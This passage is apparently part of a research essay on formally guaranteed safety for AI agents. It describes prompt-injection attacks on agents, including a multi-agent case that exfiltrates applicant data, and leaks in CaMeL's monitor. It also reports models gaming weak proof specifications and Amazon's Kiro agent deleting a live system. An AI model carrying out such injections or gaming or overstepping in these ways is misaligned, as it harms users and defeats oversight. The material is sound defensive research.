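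If the email also asks for a copy of the customer list, the agent doesn't send one, because the program has no step that does so. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this property control-flow integrity, meaning that the agent's actions stay within a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information. Outside data can determine which branch of the plan the interpreter follows, but it can't add a branch.

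An attacker could still change the account number that the quarantined model extracts. So CaMeL also records each value's sources and permitted readers, and checks a policy before every tool call. The company could require account numbers to come from its own supplier file, and CaMeL would then block the payment to Harris Ltd if the number came from the email.

Garby and colleagues note that CaMeL has no soundness theorem like theirs, and that Debenedetti and colleagues called formalization a crucial direction for further work. Garby and colleagues also found two leaks in how CaMeL tracks secrets. In one, a program sets a variable to "rich" and changes it if a customer's balance is low. CaMeL labels the variable as secret only if the change happens. When the balance is high, the variable keeps its public label, and the agent can email its value to anybody. In the other, a loop outside the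 interpreter reruns failed programs. Whether a run fails can reveal one bit of a secret, and repeated runs can reveal all of it. These are errors in CaMeL rather than in the general method, but a proof would have exposed them.

### The cost in usefulness

Most of these groups test their systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark that combines 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, banking, travel and Slack environments with planted prompt injections. The 16 banking tasks are closest to the purchasing agent's work. The table gives the share of these tasks that agents completed when not under attack. Costa and colleagues ran the first two agents, and Garby and colleagues ran the others, including Randori, an agent they built in their own language.

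| Agent | Language model | Policy checks off | Policy checks on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | GPT-4o | 98.8% | 37.5% |
| FIDES | GPT-4o | 65.0% | 52.5% |
| CaMeL | GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 37.5% |
| CaMeL | MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% | 37.5% |
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | always on | 75.0% |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | always on | 64.6% |

Garby and colleagues used only 16 tasks, so the margins of error in their results are around 20 percentage points or more. Still, CaMeL completed 37.5% of the tasks (six of 16) with both models, and Nikolaou and colleagues' results imply the same figure for CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5. This suggests that the policies, more than the model, determine how many banking tasks CaMeL can complete.

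Reported completion rates for CaMeL on all of AgentDojo vary widely. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, give 67% as its original rate. Nikolaou and colleagues' table implies 49 of the 97 tasks, or 51%. *SecureClaw* (2026), which proposes a rival system, reports that an adapted version of CaMeL completed 29 tasks, while SecureClaw and Progent completed 59 each. In that comparison, none of the 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, and Progent let through 20 more attacks than SecureClaw. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 completed 88.7% of the tasks with no such defense.

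Part of the loss in task success comes from planning in advance. The privileged model has to write code that handles a tool's output before it has any example of that output. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured this loss separately by running CaMeL without security policies on 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, a benchmark in which several agents work together. Success fell by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Better models may therefore continue to reduce the loss from planning, but they can't complete a task that the policy forbids.

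Randori does better partly because its programs can endorse data, or mark an untrusted value as trusted. The planning model writes these endorsements before the agent reads anything from outside. Without them, the completion rate with MiMo-v2.5 fell from 64.6% to 54.2%. But each endorsement is an exception to the guarantee, so the company needs to examine endorsements as carefully as its policies.

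Stronger models also resist many attacks without any of this machinery. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' multi-agent version of AgentDojo, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL. They warn against treating this as immunity, since other researchers, using attackers who adapt their methods, have found successful attacks on every leading model they tested. A fixed set of attacks can no longer distinguish such a model from a system with a guarantee, because none of them succeeds against either, but the difference will matter when someone invents a new attack.

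### Larger systems

Peters-Gill and colleagues show that CaMeL's guarantee can fail when several agents work together, even if every agent runs CaMeL. In their experiment, an attacker hid an instruction in a database of job applicants. One agent read the database, and a coordinating agent asked a third to send a summary to a colleague. The first two agents followed their plans, but the coordinator included the summary in its request. The third agent treated the whole request as a trusted instruction and also emailed the applicants' data to the attacker.

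The new protocol separates each request between agents into an instruction, which must not depend on any tool's output, and a set of variables that the receiving agent's planning model cannot read. Averaged over five models, the attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and 0% with the protocol. The protocol reduced task success on AssetOpsBench by a further 3.2 points on average. In practice, it matters whether a guarantee covers the whole system or only each agent in it.

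Long tasks on ordinary websites are harder to plan. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies the same separation to agents that operate a computer through its screen. Their plans need about ten times as many tool calls and branches as AgentDojo plans, and about half of each plan is fallback steps that don't run in a given run of the task. A plan that covers more situations gives an attacker more branches to choose from. The attacker can't add a command, but can use a fake button to mislead the model that reads the screen and send the agent down the branch the attacker prefers.

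A complete plan also has the advantage that it can be checked before the agent acts. Nikolaou and colleagues translate CaMeL's plans into a finite model and check every path through it. This lets them test for properties that a monitor can't enforce, such as a requirement that any incident ticket the agent opens is eventually resolved or passed on. In a cybersecurity example, their checker detected all seven deliberately unsafe plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL detected one. The comparison favored their checker because they had chosen rules that CaMeL cannot express. The check proves that the plan includes the required step, but the step's success still depends on the environment.

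### What these guarantees assume

A monitor's guarantee holds in every environment where the monitor works properly. This requires the monitor's code, the operating system, and the hardware to be correct. Even verified software has failed because of bugs in parts that its proofs assumed were correct. *Agenra* has a machine-checked core, but it also lists as trusted the Python code that carries calls to the core, the declarations of where data comes from, and the behavior of the tools. The system also relies on the people who approve requests, since the core can check that an approval exists but not that it was wise.

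The agent must also have no way around the monitor. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) considers the objection that a proof about a monitor shows only that the monitor enforces the rules it enforces. It answers that engineers must also build the system so that every action reaches the monitor. They can place the monitor at the one point where the agent's framework calls tools and scan the code for calls that avoid it, but both methods miss some routes. A stronger method is to configure the network or operating system so that the tools can communicate only with the monitor. For the purchasing agent, this means that only the monitor has the bank password, and that scripts run on a computer whose only connection to the internet is through the monitor.

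Claims that a monitor covers every path from an agent to the system need checking. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes a monitor inside an operating system and withdraws an earlier claim that the monitor covered all 123 such paths. In a new count, there were 59 paths, and the monitor covered 43 of them.

The labels and policies must also be correct. FIDES infers the permitted readers of an email from its sender and recipients, although someone may have shared it more widely. Costa and colleagues report that no real attack succeeded with their policies on, but they had labeled every data field that an AgentDojo attack targets as untrusted. The result shows that the checks work when the labels are correct, but a company has to choose its labels before it knows where an attack will come from.

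Observers may also learn secrets from things the labels don't cover. In an example from Tallam and Miller, a program requests a web page a secret number of times, and anyone with the page's access log can learn the number by counting the requests.

These are still assumptions about the environment, if the environment includes the company's own computers. But the company can inspect and replace those computers and chooses its own policies, and it doesn't have to predict what a supplier will write.

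### Harm through permitted actions

An agent can follow every rule and still cause harm. Of 1,296 attacks on Randori, two succeeded, both on the same task, in which the user had told the agent to read a file and make the payment it described. The attacker had replaced the file's contents. According to Garby and colleagues, CaMeL has the same weakness and treats such attacks as outside its scope. They consider this a limit of information-flow defenses in general, because the user has asked the agent to obey the document. A defense can use labels to block every payment of this kind, but not to tell which ones are fraudulent.

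This is a serious limitation for the purchasing agent, because an invoice is an outside document that requests a payment. Checking the account number against the supplier file prevents payments to strangers, but it doesn't help when a real supplier bills for goods it never delivered.

The usual reply is that limiting an agent's authority also limits the damage. Costa and colleagues say something similar about their confidentiality policy, which bounds the effects of prompt injection but does not prevent it. The spending counter limits losses from fraud through unapproved payments to £182,500 a year, which may still be more than a small company can afford. Adding a second counter with a limit of £3,000 a month would lower the annual bound to £36,000, and the proof would be the same.

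Counters can also limit harm from many small disclosures. A policy might allow the agent to answer yes-or-no questions about customer data because each answer reveals little, but 20 answers can pick out one possibility from about a million. The monitor can count the answers and block any after the fifth.

The reply works less well for claim (d), that the agent misleads no supplier to that supplier's harm. The monitor may approve an email because it goes to a permitted address and contains no customer data, but the email may still lead a supplier to expect a large order and hire staff for it. The £500 limit does not cap the supplier's loss. The company could rule out many misleading messages by restricting the agent to a standard form that asks for the price of up to 50 units. But how much a supplier could lose would still depend on how suppliers respond to the form, and the monitor has no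 information about that.

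## Choosing how much the model says and how accurate it must be

Guaranteeing claims (c) and (d), about fraud losses and misled suppliers, requires a description of how suppliers and fraudsters may respond to the agent. The owner has to decide how detailed that description should be, and anyone asked to rely on the guarantee will want to know whether it has been verified.

### What a proof about a model can establish

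On October 5, 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The people who assessed the threat doubted the report, partly because the Soviet leader was in New York. The radar signals had in fact reflected off the rising moon. In *The Limits of Correctness*, Smith (1985) asks whether proving the system's program correct would have prevented the false alarm.

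Smith thinks not. He pictures a program, a model and the world in a row. Mathematics can relate the program to the model, but there is no comparable theory of how the model relates to the world. A so-called proof of correctness shows that a program agrees with a specification, and programmers write both in terms of the same model. The designers at Thule hadn't thought of the moon, so it would have been missing from the specification as well as the program. Simulations have the same weakness, because their results also follow from the model.

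Fetzer (1988) went further in *Program Verification*, arguing that we can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but no proof can guarantee how a running program will perform, because it is part of a physical system. In an angry response, *Editorial Process Verification*, Ardis, Basili and eight colleagues (1989) accused him of attacking a straw man, saying that nobody in their field promised an absolute guarantee. Fetzer answered that Tony Hoare, one of the field's founders, had promised one.

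Barwise's *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989) quotes Hoare's claim, central to the dispute, that we can deduce from a program's text all the consequences of executing it. A reader, Richard Dudley, pointed out that the quotation omitted Hoare's words "in any given environment". Barwise replied that these words could refer either to a computer's physical surroundings or to a mathematical model of them, and on his account deduction gives certainty only about the model. Nancy Leveson, who had signed the letter against Fetzer, later wrote in a column quoted by the blogger egdaylight that formal verification can show only that two formal models are consistent.

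Models of natural systems are harder to verify than models of computers, whose designs we know. *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) discusses models of groundwater and rock, which governments use to judge, for example, whether a site for nuclear waste will be safe. It argues that we can verify a model only if it describes a closed system, in which every component has been independently established as correct. Natural systems are open, so models of them can't meet this condition. Even if a model's predictions match the observations, a different model might match them equally well, or two errors in the model might be canceling out.

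The purchasing agent's owner has the same problem. The owner could model a supplier as honest, or as one that is honest until an order exceeds £5,000 and then disappears with the money. Both models predict the same 500 correct invoices for small orders, so those invoices give the owner no reason to prefer the first.

Oreskes and colleagues accept that observations can confirm a model, meaning support it to some degree, and that many varied observations support it more than a few similar ones. But they also cite a review of five models whose forecasts researchers later checked, and none had predicted accurately. Such models typically fail because they misdescribe the system or because the system later changes unexpectedly. Oreskes and colleagues expect the same limits to apply to many economic models.

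The usual reply is that engineers rely on unproven models all the time, and with good reason. Barwise treats program verification as ordinary applied mathematics: a theorem about a model applies to the world to the extent that the model fits, and we learn how well it fits from experience. According to TU Delft's engineering textbook *Verification, Calibration and Validation*, a model needs to be only as accurate as the question requires. Oreskes herself, writing with Bokulich in *Models in the Geosciences* (2017), calls modeling indispensable to those sciences.

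This reply is convincing for a bridge but less so for an agent that deals with people. Barwise acknowledges this, since he thinks modeling a program's users and surroundings is far harder than modeling a computer. Smith gives the example of telephone companies, which have good models of connections and of how many calls people make but couldn't possibly model what callers say to each other. The purchasing agent's environment likewise includes both a bank ledger that follows fixed rules and emails that can contain anything.

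However, a guarantee requires only that the real environment belongs to the set S, not that the model is true in the sense that Oreskes and colleagues reject. The owner can make this more likely by choosing a less specific model.

### Four kinds of model

Suppose the agent orders a part from a new supplier. The table lists four models of what may happen next, the guarantees each can support, and what would make each one false.

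| Kind of model | Example | What a proof can give | The model is false if |
|---|---|---|---|
| One exact model | The part arrives on day 5 | The exact course of events | The part arrives on day 6 |
| One probabilistic model | The part never arrives with probability 0.004 | A single figure for the probability of failure | The true probability is 0.005 |
| A set of permitted responses | The part arrives or it doesn't, but the supplier can't take more than the price | A claim that something never happens | The supplier takes more than the price |
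| A set of probability distributions | The part never arrives with a probability between 0.001 and 0.01 | An upper limit on the probability of failure | The true probability is 0.02 |

A company has no hope of modeling a supplier exactly, though an exact model may be reasonable for a program whose code the company can read. A single probabilistic model is nearly always slightly wrong, and the owner can't tell how wrong from any one order.

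A set of permitted responses is much easier to defend. A single observation outside the set also refutes it, whereas a run of bad luck is compatible with almost any probability. The proof for the spending counter used a model of this kind, in which the outside world could send the agent anything. But such a model can't distinguish rare events from common ones. A model that forbids fraud is false, and one that permits fraud permits it on every order, so the only limit on the company's losses is the total the agent can spend.

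Claim (c) therefore requires a set of probability distributions. The owner needs to know only a range that contains the chance of fraud, not the exact chance.

### Planning for the worst distribution in a set

The standard mathematical framework for such sets builds on the Markov decision process, a model of decisions made one after another. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines an ordinary Markov decision process by its states, its actions, a starting distribution, a reward for each move from one state to another, and the probability P of each next state given the current state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. So if a supplier becomes less reliable after being paid late, the state has to record the late payment.

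The probabilities usually come from data, and small errors in them can change which plan looks best. El Ghaoui and Nilim (2005) give this sensitivity as the reason for a robust version, in which P may be any member of an uncertainty set U. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, whose paper also appeared in final form in 2005, developed much the same theory. A policy π, the rule by which the agent chooses its actions, then has a worst-case return:

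> worst-case return of π = min over P in U of E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

E is the average over chance events when the agent follows π and the environment follows P. The rewards at successive steps are r₀, r₁ and so on, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The agent looks for the policy with the highest worst-case return. Grand-Clément describes the problem as a type of two-player game, in which an imagined opponent picks the least favorable probabilities that U allows.

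For example, suppose an agent can buy parts from an established supplier, with an estimated fraud chance of 0.003 per order, or through a new marketplace, with an estimate of 0.001 based on a handful of orders. An agent that trusts these estimates uses the marketplace. But the evidence may support only ranges of 0.002 to 0.004 for the supplier and 0.0005 to 0.02 for the marketplace. Over 100 orders, the worst-case probability of at least one fraud is then 0.33 with the supplier and 0.87 with the marketplace, so a robust agent chooses the supplier.

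Finding the best policy is hard for an arbitrary set U. *Bring Your Own (Non-Robust) Algorithm to Solve Robust MDPs* (2023) notes that the general problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Most work therefore assumes that U is rectangular. In the simplest version, each pair of a state s and an action a has its own set U(s, a) of permitted distributions, and the choice from one set doesn't restrict the choice from another. The value v(s) of being in state s then satisfies an equation that a computer can solve by repeated substitution:

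> v(s) = max over a of min over p in U(s, a) of Σ p(s′)[r(s, a, s′) + γv(s′)]

The agent picks the action that does best when the next state s′ is drawn from the least favorable permitted distribution p. For each possible next state, the sum includes the immediate reward plus the discounted later value, weighted by that state's probability.

Almost the same calculation gives the guarantee we want. Let F(k, s) be the worst-case probability that an agent in state s violates the specification within the next k steps. F is 1 in any state where a violation has already happened and 0 in any other state when k is 0. Otherwise, if the agent's policy chooses action a in state s:

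> F(k, s) = max over p in U(s, a) of Σ p(s′)F(k − 1, s′)

The value of F at the start of an H-step run is a valid δ (the failure probability the guarantee allows) for every environment consistent with U.

Rectangularity can make this figure higher than it needs to be. Suppose the company doesn't know whether fraudsters prefer email or the marketplace, but its bank can show that the two fraud rates never add up to more than 0.012. A rectangular set leaves out that link, so both rates can reach their maximums together. The figure is still a correct upper limit, because the larger set includes every case the bank's figures allow. Grand-Clément also covers sets that preserve some such links.

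### When no hypothesis is true

A robust decision process starts with one fixed set of possible models. An agent that learns would ideally start with many hypotheses about its environment and drop those that fail. In the usual Bayesian approach, the agent gives each hypothesis a probability and updates it as evidence comes in. The main theorems for this approach assume that one of the hypotheses is true. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues rely on the same assumption in their proposal for a safety check on an agent's actions, which judges each action by the most pessimistic hypothesis that is still plausible.

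That assumption is doubtful for an agent on the web, because the agent is too small to hold a complete hypothesis about its environment. Such a hypothesis would have to include other companies' agents, some as complex as the agent itself, and people who are trying to predict what the agent will do.

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory developed by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, replaces complete hypotheses with partial ones. Each partial hypothesis is a set of probability distributions that fixes some features of the environment and leaves the rest open. For instance, the set might contain every distribution in which only a manager ever changes the supplier file, whatever arrives by email. The agent values each action by its worst-case result within the set. If the real environment has the fixed feature, the agent can learn to rely on it without a correct theory of emails.

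An agent that only ran Bayes' rule on every distribution in the set could abandon plans it had good reason to make, so the theory also keeps track of what was at stake in events that didn't happen. It is still mostly theorems about idealized agents, and it assumes that at least one of the partial hypotheses is true. But a company can make a hypothesis like "only managers change the supplier file" true, which nobody could do for a complete description of the internet.

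### How small errors add up

Total variation distance is a convenient way to state how accurate a single probabilistic model must be. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Suppose that after every possible history, the model's distribution for the next observation is within distance e of the true one.

We can imagine running the agent in the model and in the real environment side by side, with the same random choices by the agent in both. While the two histories are identical, we can match up the chance events so that the next observations are also identical with probability at least 1 − e. The two runs therefore stay identical for all H steps with probability at least (1 − e)^H. A violation can occur in one run and not the other only if they separate, so the model's figure for the failure probability is wrong by at most:

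> 1 − (1 − e)^H

With e = 0.001, this limit is about 0.01 for 10 steps, 0.10 for 100 and 0.63 for 1,000. The purchasing agent takes 200 steps a day, so the model's figure could be almost useless by the end of the first week. Keeping the error below 0.01 requires an e of about 0.00001 for 1,000 steps and about 0.0000025 for a month of 4,000 steps.

The limit can't be improved without further assumptions. Suppose the model contains no fraud, but the real environment has a 0.001 chance of fraud at each step. Over 1,000 steps, the predicted probability of fraud is zero, while the true probability is 0.63.

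Observation can't establish such accuracy in a useful time. Suppose the owner only wants to check, with 95% confidence, that an event missing from the model occurs in fewer than 1 in 100,000 steps. The agent would have to work for about 300,000 steps, or six years, without the event occurring, and the company's suppliers would have to behave the same way throughout. Babuška and Oden (2006), in *The Reliability of Computer Predictions*, reach a similar judgment about models of physical events. They think people can check a program's calculations with high confidence, and that validating the model is the main bottleneck.

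The calculation also requires the error to be small after every history, not just common ones. A model fitted to years of emails between suppliers and human staff might predict those emails very accurately but do poorly on the replies suppliers send once they realize they are dealing with software.

### Models that overstate the danger

These figures apply to models that try to predict everything, so they don't rule out useful models of open environments. Total variation distance counts every difference between the model and the world, including the wording of each email. A model that can't predict the wording at all has an error close to 1 at each step, but this doesn't affect the spending counter's guarantee. Only errors that lower the calculated probability of failure matter for a guarantee.

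A coarse model can therefore support a valid guarantee if its only errors overstate the danger. For claim (c), suppose the owner believes that the chance of fraud on any order is between 0.001 and 0.01, whatever happened on earlier orders. *Beyond discounted returns* (2023) notes that in sets of this kind, we can always find a worst case for a fixed policy at an extreme point, which for a range means one of its two ends. The chance of at least one fraud in 100 orders is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 0.10, at the lower end and 1 − 0.99^100, or about 0.63, at the upper end.

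If the true chance of fraud per order is 0.002, the chance of at least one fraud is 0.18. The figure of 0.63 is still a correct upper limit, though it is far too high as a forecast. It is also much easier to support with evidence. About 300 orders without a fraud would give the owner 95% confidence that the rate was below 0.01, as long as suppliers kept behaving as they did during those orders.

The safe direction of error depends on the action. In the cold store example, a model that overstates the chance that the email is forged makes paying look more dangerous than it is and refusing look safer than it is. To be sound for both dangers, the range for that chance has to extend far enough in both directions. If it runs from certainly genuine to certainly forged, we are back to a failure probability of at least one half.

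Even when the direction is clear, a limit of 0.63 is too loose for the owner to use. It also doesn't bound the company's losses, since a single fraud could take £40,000. A cap on each order solves both problems. If no order can exceed £500, 100 orders can't lose more than £50,000. The fraud range puts the chance of fraud on each order no higher than 0.01, so the probability of more than four frauds in 100 orders is at most 0.0034. The owner can therefore claim that fraud on 100 orders will cost no more than £2,000, with δ equal to 0.0034.

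This result depends heavily on the condition "whatever has happened on earlier orders". Suppose the owner knows only that one order in 100 is fraudulent on average. That average is compatible with a 20% chance that a gang targets the company and defrauds it on five orders, and an 80% chance of no fraud at all. The probability of losing more than £2,000 is then 0.2, almost 60 times the earlier figure. Fraudsters who succeed once have a reason to try again, so the owner would need evidence about repeat attempts as well as the overall rate.

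## Modelling software and the internet

Software is the part of an agent's environment that people can model best. The purchasing agent might write a script that takes a list of quotes and returns the cheapest. A proof can show that the script does this for every possible list. But the script depends on libraries of ready-made code, an operating system, hardware, and a compiler that translates it into instructions for the processor. If any of these has a fault, the script may return the wrong quote despite the proof, so they are all part of the script's environment.

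### A verified operating system kernel

Engineers can remove some of these assumptions by verifying the other parts too. The best-known example is seL4, a kernel, which is the part of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps programs apart. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, puts its size at 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, whereas mainstream operating systems have tens of millions. The kernel is this small because it leaves file storage, networking and device drivers to ordinary programs.

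The central proof shows that the kernel's C code does what its specification requires. Further proofs establish formal versions of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Another shows that the compiled program behaves like the C code, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

The first proof, completed in 2009, ran to 200,000 lines, or about 3,500 printed pages, according to *Proof Statistics* by Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel. Heiser says the proof took 11 person-years. The group gives about 25 person-years for the whole project, including design, programming and new tools. It found 160 bugs in the C code, 16 through testing and student projects before verification began in earnest and 144 during verification. Heiser reports that the effort grows with the square of the specification's size. By that rule, a specification ten times as large would have taken 1,100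 person-years, though splitting a system into independent modules can save some of the work.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions that remain. The hardware must work as the formal model predicts. On ARM processors, about 340 lines of low-level assembly code and about 1,200 lines of start-up code must be correct. The proofs also assume that no device overwrites the kernel's memory. Some devices can write to memory without going through the processor, so their drivers need separate verification.

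The confidentiality proof assumes that the hardware model includes every channel through which information could leak, but the developers know that the model leaves out timing. A program might therefore learn a secret from how long an operation takes. The theorem is still true, but it covers only the channels in the model. Heiser adds that the proofs currently apply only when the kernel runs on a single processor core.

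A company that ran the £500 spending counter on seL4 could replace the vague assumption "the operating system works" with this list. That would be an improvement, because engineers can examine each item separately. They would still need to verify the counter's own code and make sure that only the counter can reach the bank.

The kernel also makes it safer to use software that nobody has verified. LionsOS, an operating system built on seL4, can run an ordinary Linux device driver inside a virtual machine. If extra hardware restricts which memory the device can reach, the driver can't damage the rest of the system, whatever it does. Engineers can establish this without a model of the driver. But isolation can't keep the device working if its driver fails.

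### Where verified software has failed

Researchers have tested how well such assumptions hold by looking for bugs in verified software. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues generated random C programs, compiled each one with several compilers and compared the results. If the results differed, at least one compiler was wrong. Over three years, they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs in 11 compilers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two widely used open-source compilers.

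One of the 11 was CompCert, a compiler with a proof that its output preserves the meaning of the original program. Six bugs made it silently produce wrong code, all in its front end, which the proof didn't cover. One of them made a compiled program treat −1 as greater than 1. Two more bugs came from CompCert's formal model of the PowerPC processor. One type of instruction has room for only a 16-bit number, but the model omitted this limit because the developers expected the next tool, the assembler, to catch any number that was too large. CompCert therefore produced instructions containing numbers that were too large, such as −44,432, and the assembler caught them.

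Yang and colleagues found no bugs in CompCert's middle stages, which optimize the program, but they found bugs in the middle stages of every other compiler they tested. By early 2011, they could no longer make CompCert's latest development version produce wrong code, despite spending about six years of processor time trying.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three verified systems called IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. In a distributed system, several computers work together, for example by keeping copies of the same data. Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs:

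| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified code connecting the verified program to the network and disk | 11 | A server crashes when a request arrives in pieces |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool reports success when the proof checker has crashed |
| Specifications | 2 | A specification allows a server to carry out one request twice |
| Verified protocols | 0 | |

The search for protocol bugs in the verified systems lasted more than eight months. By contrast, users and developers of four unverified systems had reported 12 protocol bugs in a single year. The unverified systems are larger and have many more users, so the totals aren't directly comparable, but the result suggests that the proofs prevented the errors they covered.

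Several of the 16 bugs came from false assumptions about the environment. Chapar's servers exchanged updates over UDP, a network protocol that can lose a message or deliver it twice, but the proof assumed a reliable network. When a message arrived twice, an old value could overwrite a newer one. Chapar's developers replied, correctly, that the proved property holds if communication works as the proof assumes. But the real network was outside the set S of environments the theorem covered.

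Verdi's server used line breaks to separate commands but didn't check for line breaks in a client's text. A client could so insert extra commands into a single request, much as an attacker can hide instructions for an agent in an email.

The IronFleet bug in the table shows how a proof can succeed when the specification is too weak. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of the program to switch off the code that ignores duplicate requests, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers disagreed that this was a bug because they didn't think their specified property included handling each request only once, but someone who built a payment system on IronFleet might have expected that guarantee.

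The errors in both studies were in the unverified code, the models, the specifications and the tools, not in the proofs' reasoning. In the distributed systems, the components with bugs typically had only a few hundred lines of code. Fonseca and colleagues wrote tests for these components that, for example, duplicated messages and interrupted disk writes. The tests detected 13 of the 16 bugs. Engineers can thoroughly test assumptions about a network when the program depends on the network in only a few ways.

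### Programs that write their own proofs

Proofs have taken too much work for most software, but language models are reducing that work. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models could write both a program and its proof from a formal specification, a task called vericoding. It used three languages: Dafny, Verus and Lean. An automatic solver handles much of the routine reasoning in Dafny and Verus, whereas a proof in Lean usually needs more explicit steps. The table shows the share of tasks that the models completed, usually with five attempts at each.

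| Language | Best single model | At least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82% |
| Verus | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44% |
| Lean | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 27% |

The tasks differed between languages, which could explain part of the gap. *AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark by Zhao, Yang and colleagues, uses the same 77 classical algorithms, with identical requirements, in all three languages. Dafny was still the easiest for models.

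Scores on the Verina benchmark have risen quickly. Each of its 189 problems requires a model to prove that a given Lean program meets its specification. In the original evaluation, the best specialized systems solved about 11% and the best general-purpose model 3.6%, according to *Running Claude Opus 4.5 on the Verina Benchmark* (2026). Logical Intelligence claims in *Aleph Reaches State‑of‑the‑Art* that its agent, Aleph, scored 100%, and says that the benchmark's authors confirmed the result.

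These problems are small compared with an operating system. Most of Bursuc and colleagues' tasks need fewer than 100 lines of code. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) also introduces a benchmark built from a verified cryptography library that the messaging service Signal uses, and describes the first results on it as weak. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) gives an example from seL4 in which two reasoning models identified the project but couldn't correctly apply one of its specialized proof methods. Verifying large systems therefore remains difficult, although the Verina scores suggest this could change quickly.

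### What cheaper proofs leave to do

Even if machines can write most proofs, people still have to decide what the machines should prove and what they may assume. Tan's experiments show why the choice of what to prove matters. He trained models to write verified Dafny programs by rewarding them when the verifier accepted their work. The reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but some of the gain came from exploiting weak specifications. For example, if the purchasing agent's script must return a number no higher than any quote on the list, and all the quotes are positive, a program that always returns zero meets the specification and is easy to prove correct. After removing tasks with weak specifications and letting the models revise their answers, Tan measured a rise from 9.7% to 31.1%.

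Bursuc and colleagues found similar problems when they inspected a sample of successful solutions by hand. About 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations from a different language. The proofs for these specifications were valid, but they didn't prove what the original author intended.

Training a model against a verifier also makes errors in the verifier more dangerous. The IronFleet tool that reported success after a crash would have accepted any program that caused the crash. A human programmer might never write such a program, but a model rewarded for passing verification could find one by trial and error.

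However, proofs that take little effort can also help people find weak specifications. Fonseca and colleagues wrote a tool that disables random pieces of a program and checks whether the rest still passes verification. If it does, the specification may be missing a requirement. For one IronFleet function, the tool took an average of 8,015 attempts to find such a change, which would be a lot of work if each attempt needed a handwritten proof. They also proved that, under IronFleet's specification, a single operation on a counter could leave it with any value. People are more likely to notice a problem when they see an unwelcome consequence like this than when they read the specification itself.

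Making proofs easier to produce will therefore help with specifications as well as programs, though people still have to judge whether a specification's consequences are acceptable. It will help with models of the environment only where the company has the code, for example of a library or an operating system, and can replace an assumption with a proof. The company can't do this for a supplier's server, because it has neither the code nor any control over when the supplier changes it.

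Even software on the company's own computers can change. Tan describes an attack in March 2026 in which someone inserted malicious code into LiteLLM, a tool that connects applications to language models. Coding assistants with permission to install software at several companies automatically downloaded and ran the altered version. A proof about the previous version would still have been correct, but it would no longer have applied to the program on those computers. The company can avoid this problem by keeping a fixed copy of each library and checking every update before the agent can use it.

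A proof about a program also doesn't establish that running it is a good idea, because a script can delete exactly what its specification says and still do a great deal of damage. According to Tan, Amazon's coding agent Kiro had access to a live system and responded to a routine problem by deleting and recreating that system, which caused a 13-hour outage.

### Why websites are harder to model than programs

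The page an agent sees shows only part of a website's state. Suppose a supplier's page lists one compressor in stock. The server may already have reserved it for someone else, or the server may be about to charge a higher price to buyers from the agent's region. These possibilities produce the same page now but different pages after the agent clicks "Buy". The agent could look for clues elsewhere on the site, but the supplier chooses what the site displays.

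The website can also change between the agent's visits, or during one. The supplier may redesign the order form, and other companies' agents may buy the last compressor while the purchasing agent is comparing prices. Some of those agents may be attackers. Tan reports that agents run by CodeWall, a security company, broke into live systems in demonstrations. One gained access to the consulting firm McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours, and another took over a recruitment platform after telephoning the company's voice bot. A supplier's website that was safe in the morning could therefore be under an attacker's control by the afternoon.

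The company could learn a model of the web from data by recording many visits to suppliers' sites and training a neural network to predict the page that follows each click. The agent could then plan by comparing the likely results of several clicks before choosing one.

But hidden information limits how accurate these predictions can be. Suppose that in 3% of visits where the page lists one compressor in stock, someone else has already bought it. A model that predicts a single next page will be wrong at least 3% of the time at this step, however much data it is trained on, unless something else the agent has seen reveals the sale. If a task had 20 steps like this, with independent errors, the model would predict the whole sequence correctly at most about 54% of the time. A model that predicts probabilities could assign the sale the correct 3% probability, but that figure might change as soon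 as more companies started using purchasing agents.

Researchers can avoid many of these problems by testing agents on a copy of a website that they host themselves. They can read its database to check whether an order went through, restore it to the same state after each run, and keep other buyers out. Because they have the site's code, they also have an exact model of it. But a high score on the copy doesn't show how the agent will cope with a live site that has changed since they made the copy, or one that an attacker has altered.

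Yang and colleagues found a related weakness in ordinary compiler testing. Developers had checked their compilers against fixed test suites, but random programs still exposed hundreds of bugs because they combined language features in unusual ways. C has a written standard, so the researchers could restrict their tests to programs with one correct meaning. No such standard defines what a supplier's page may contain, so a representative range of websites is much harder to generate.

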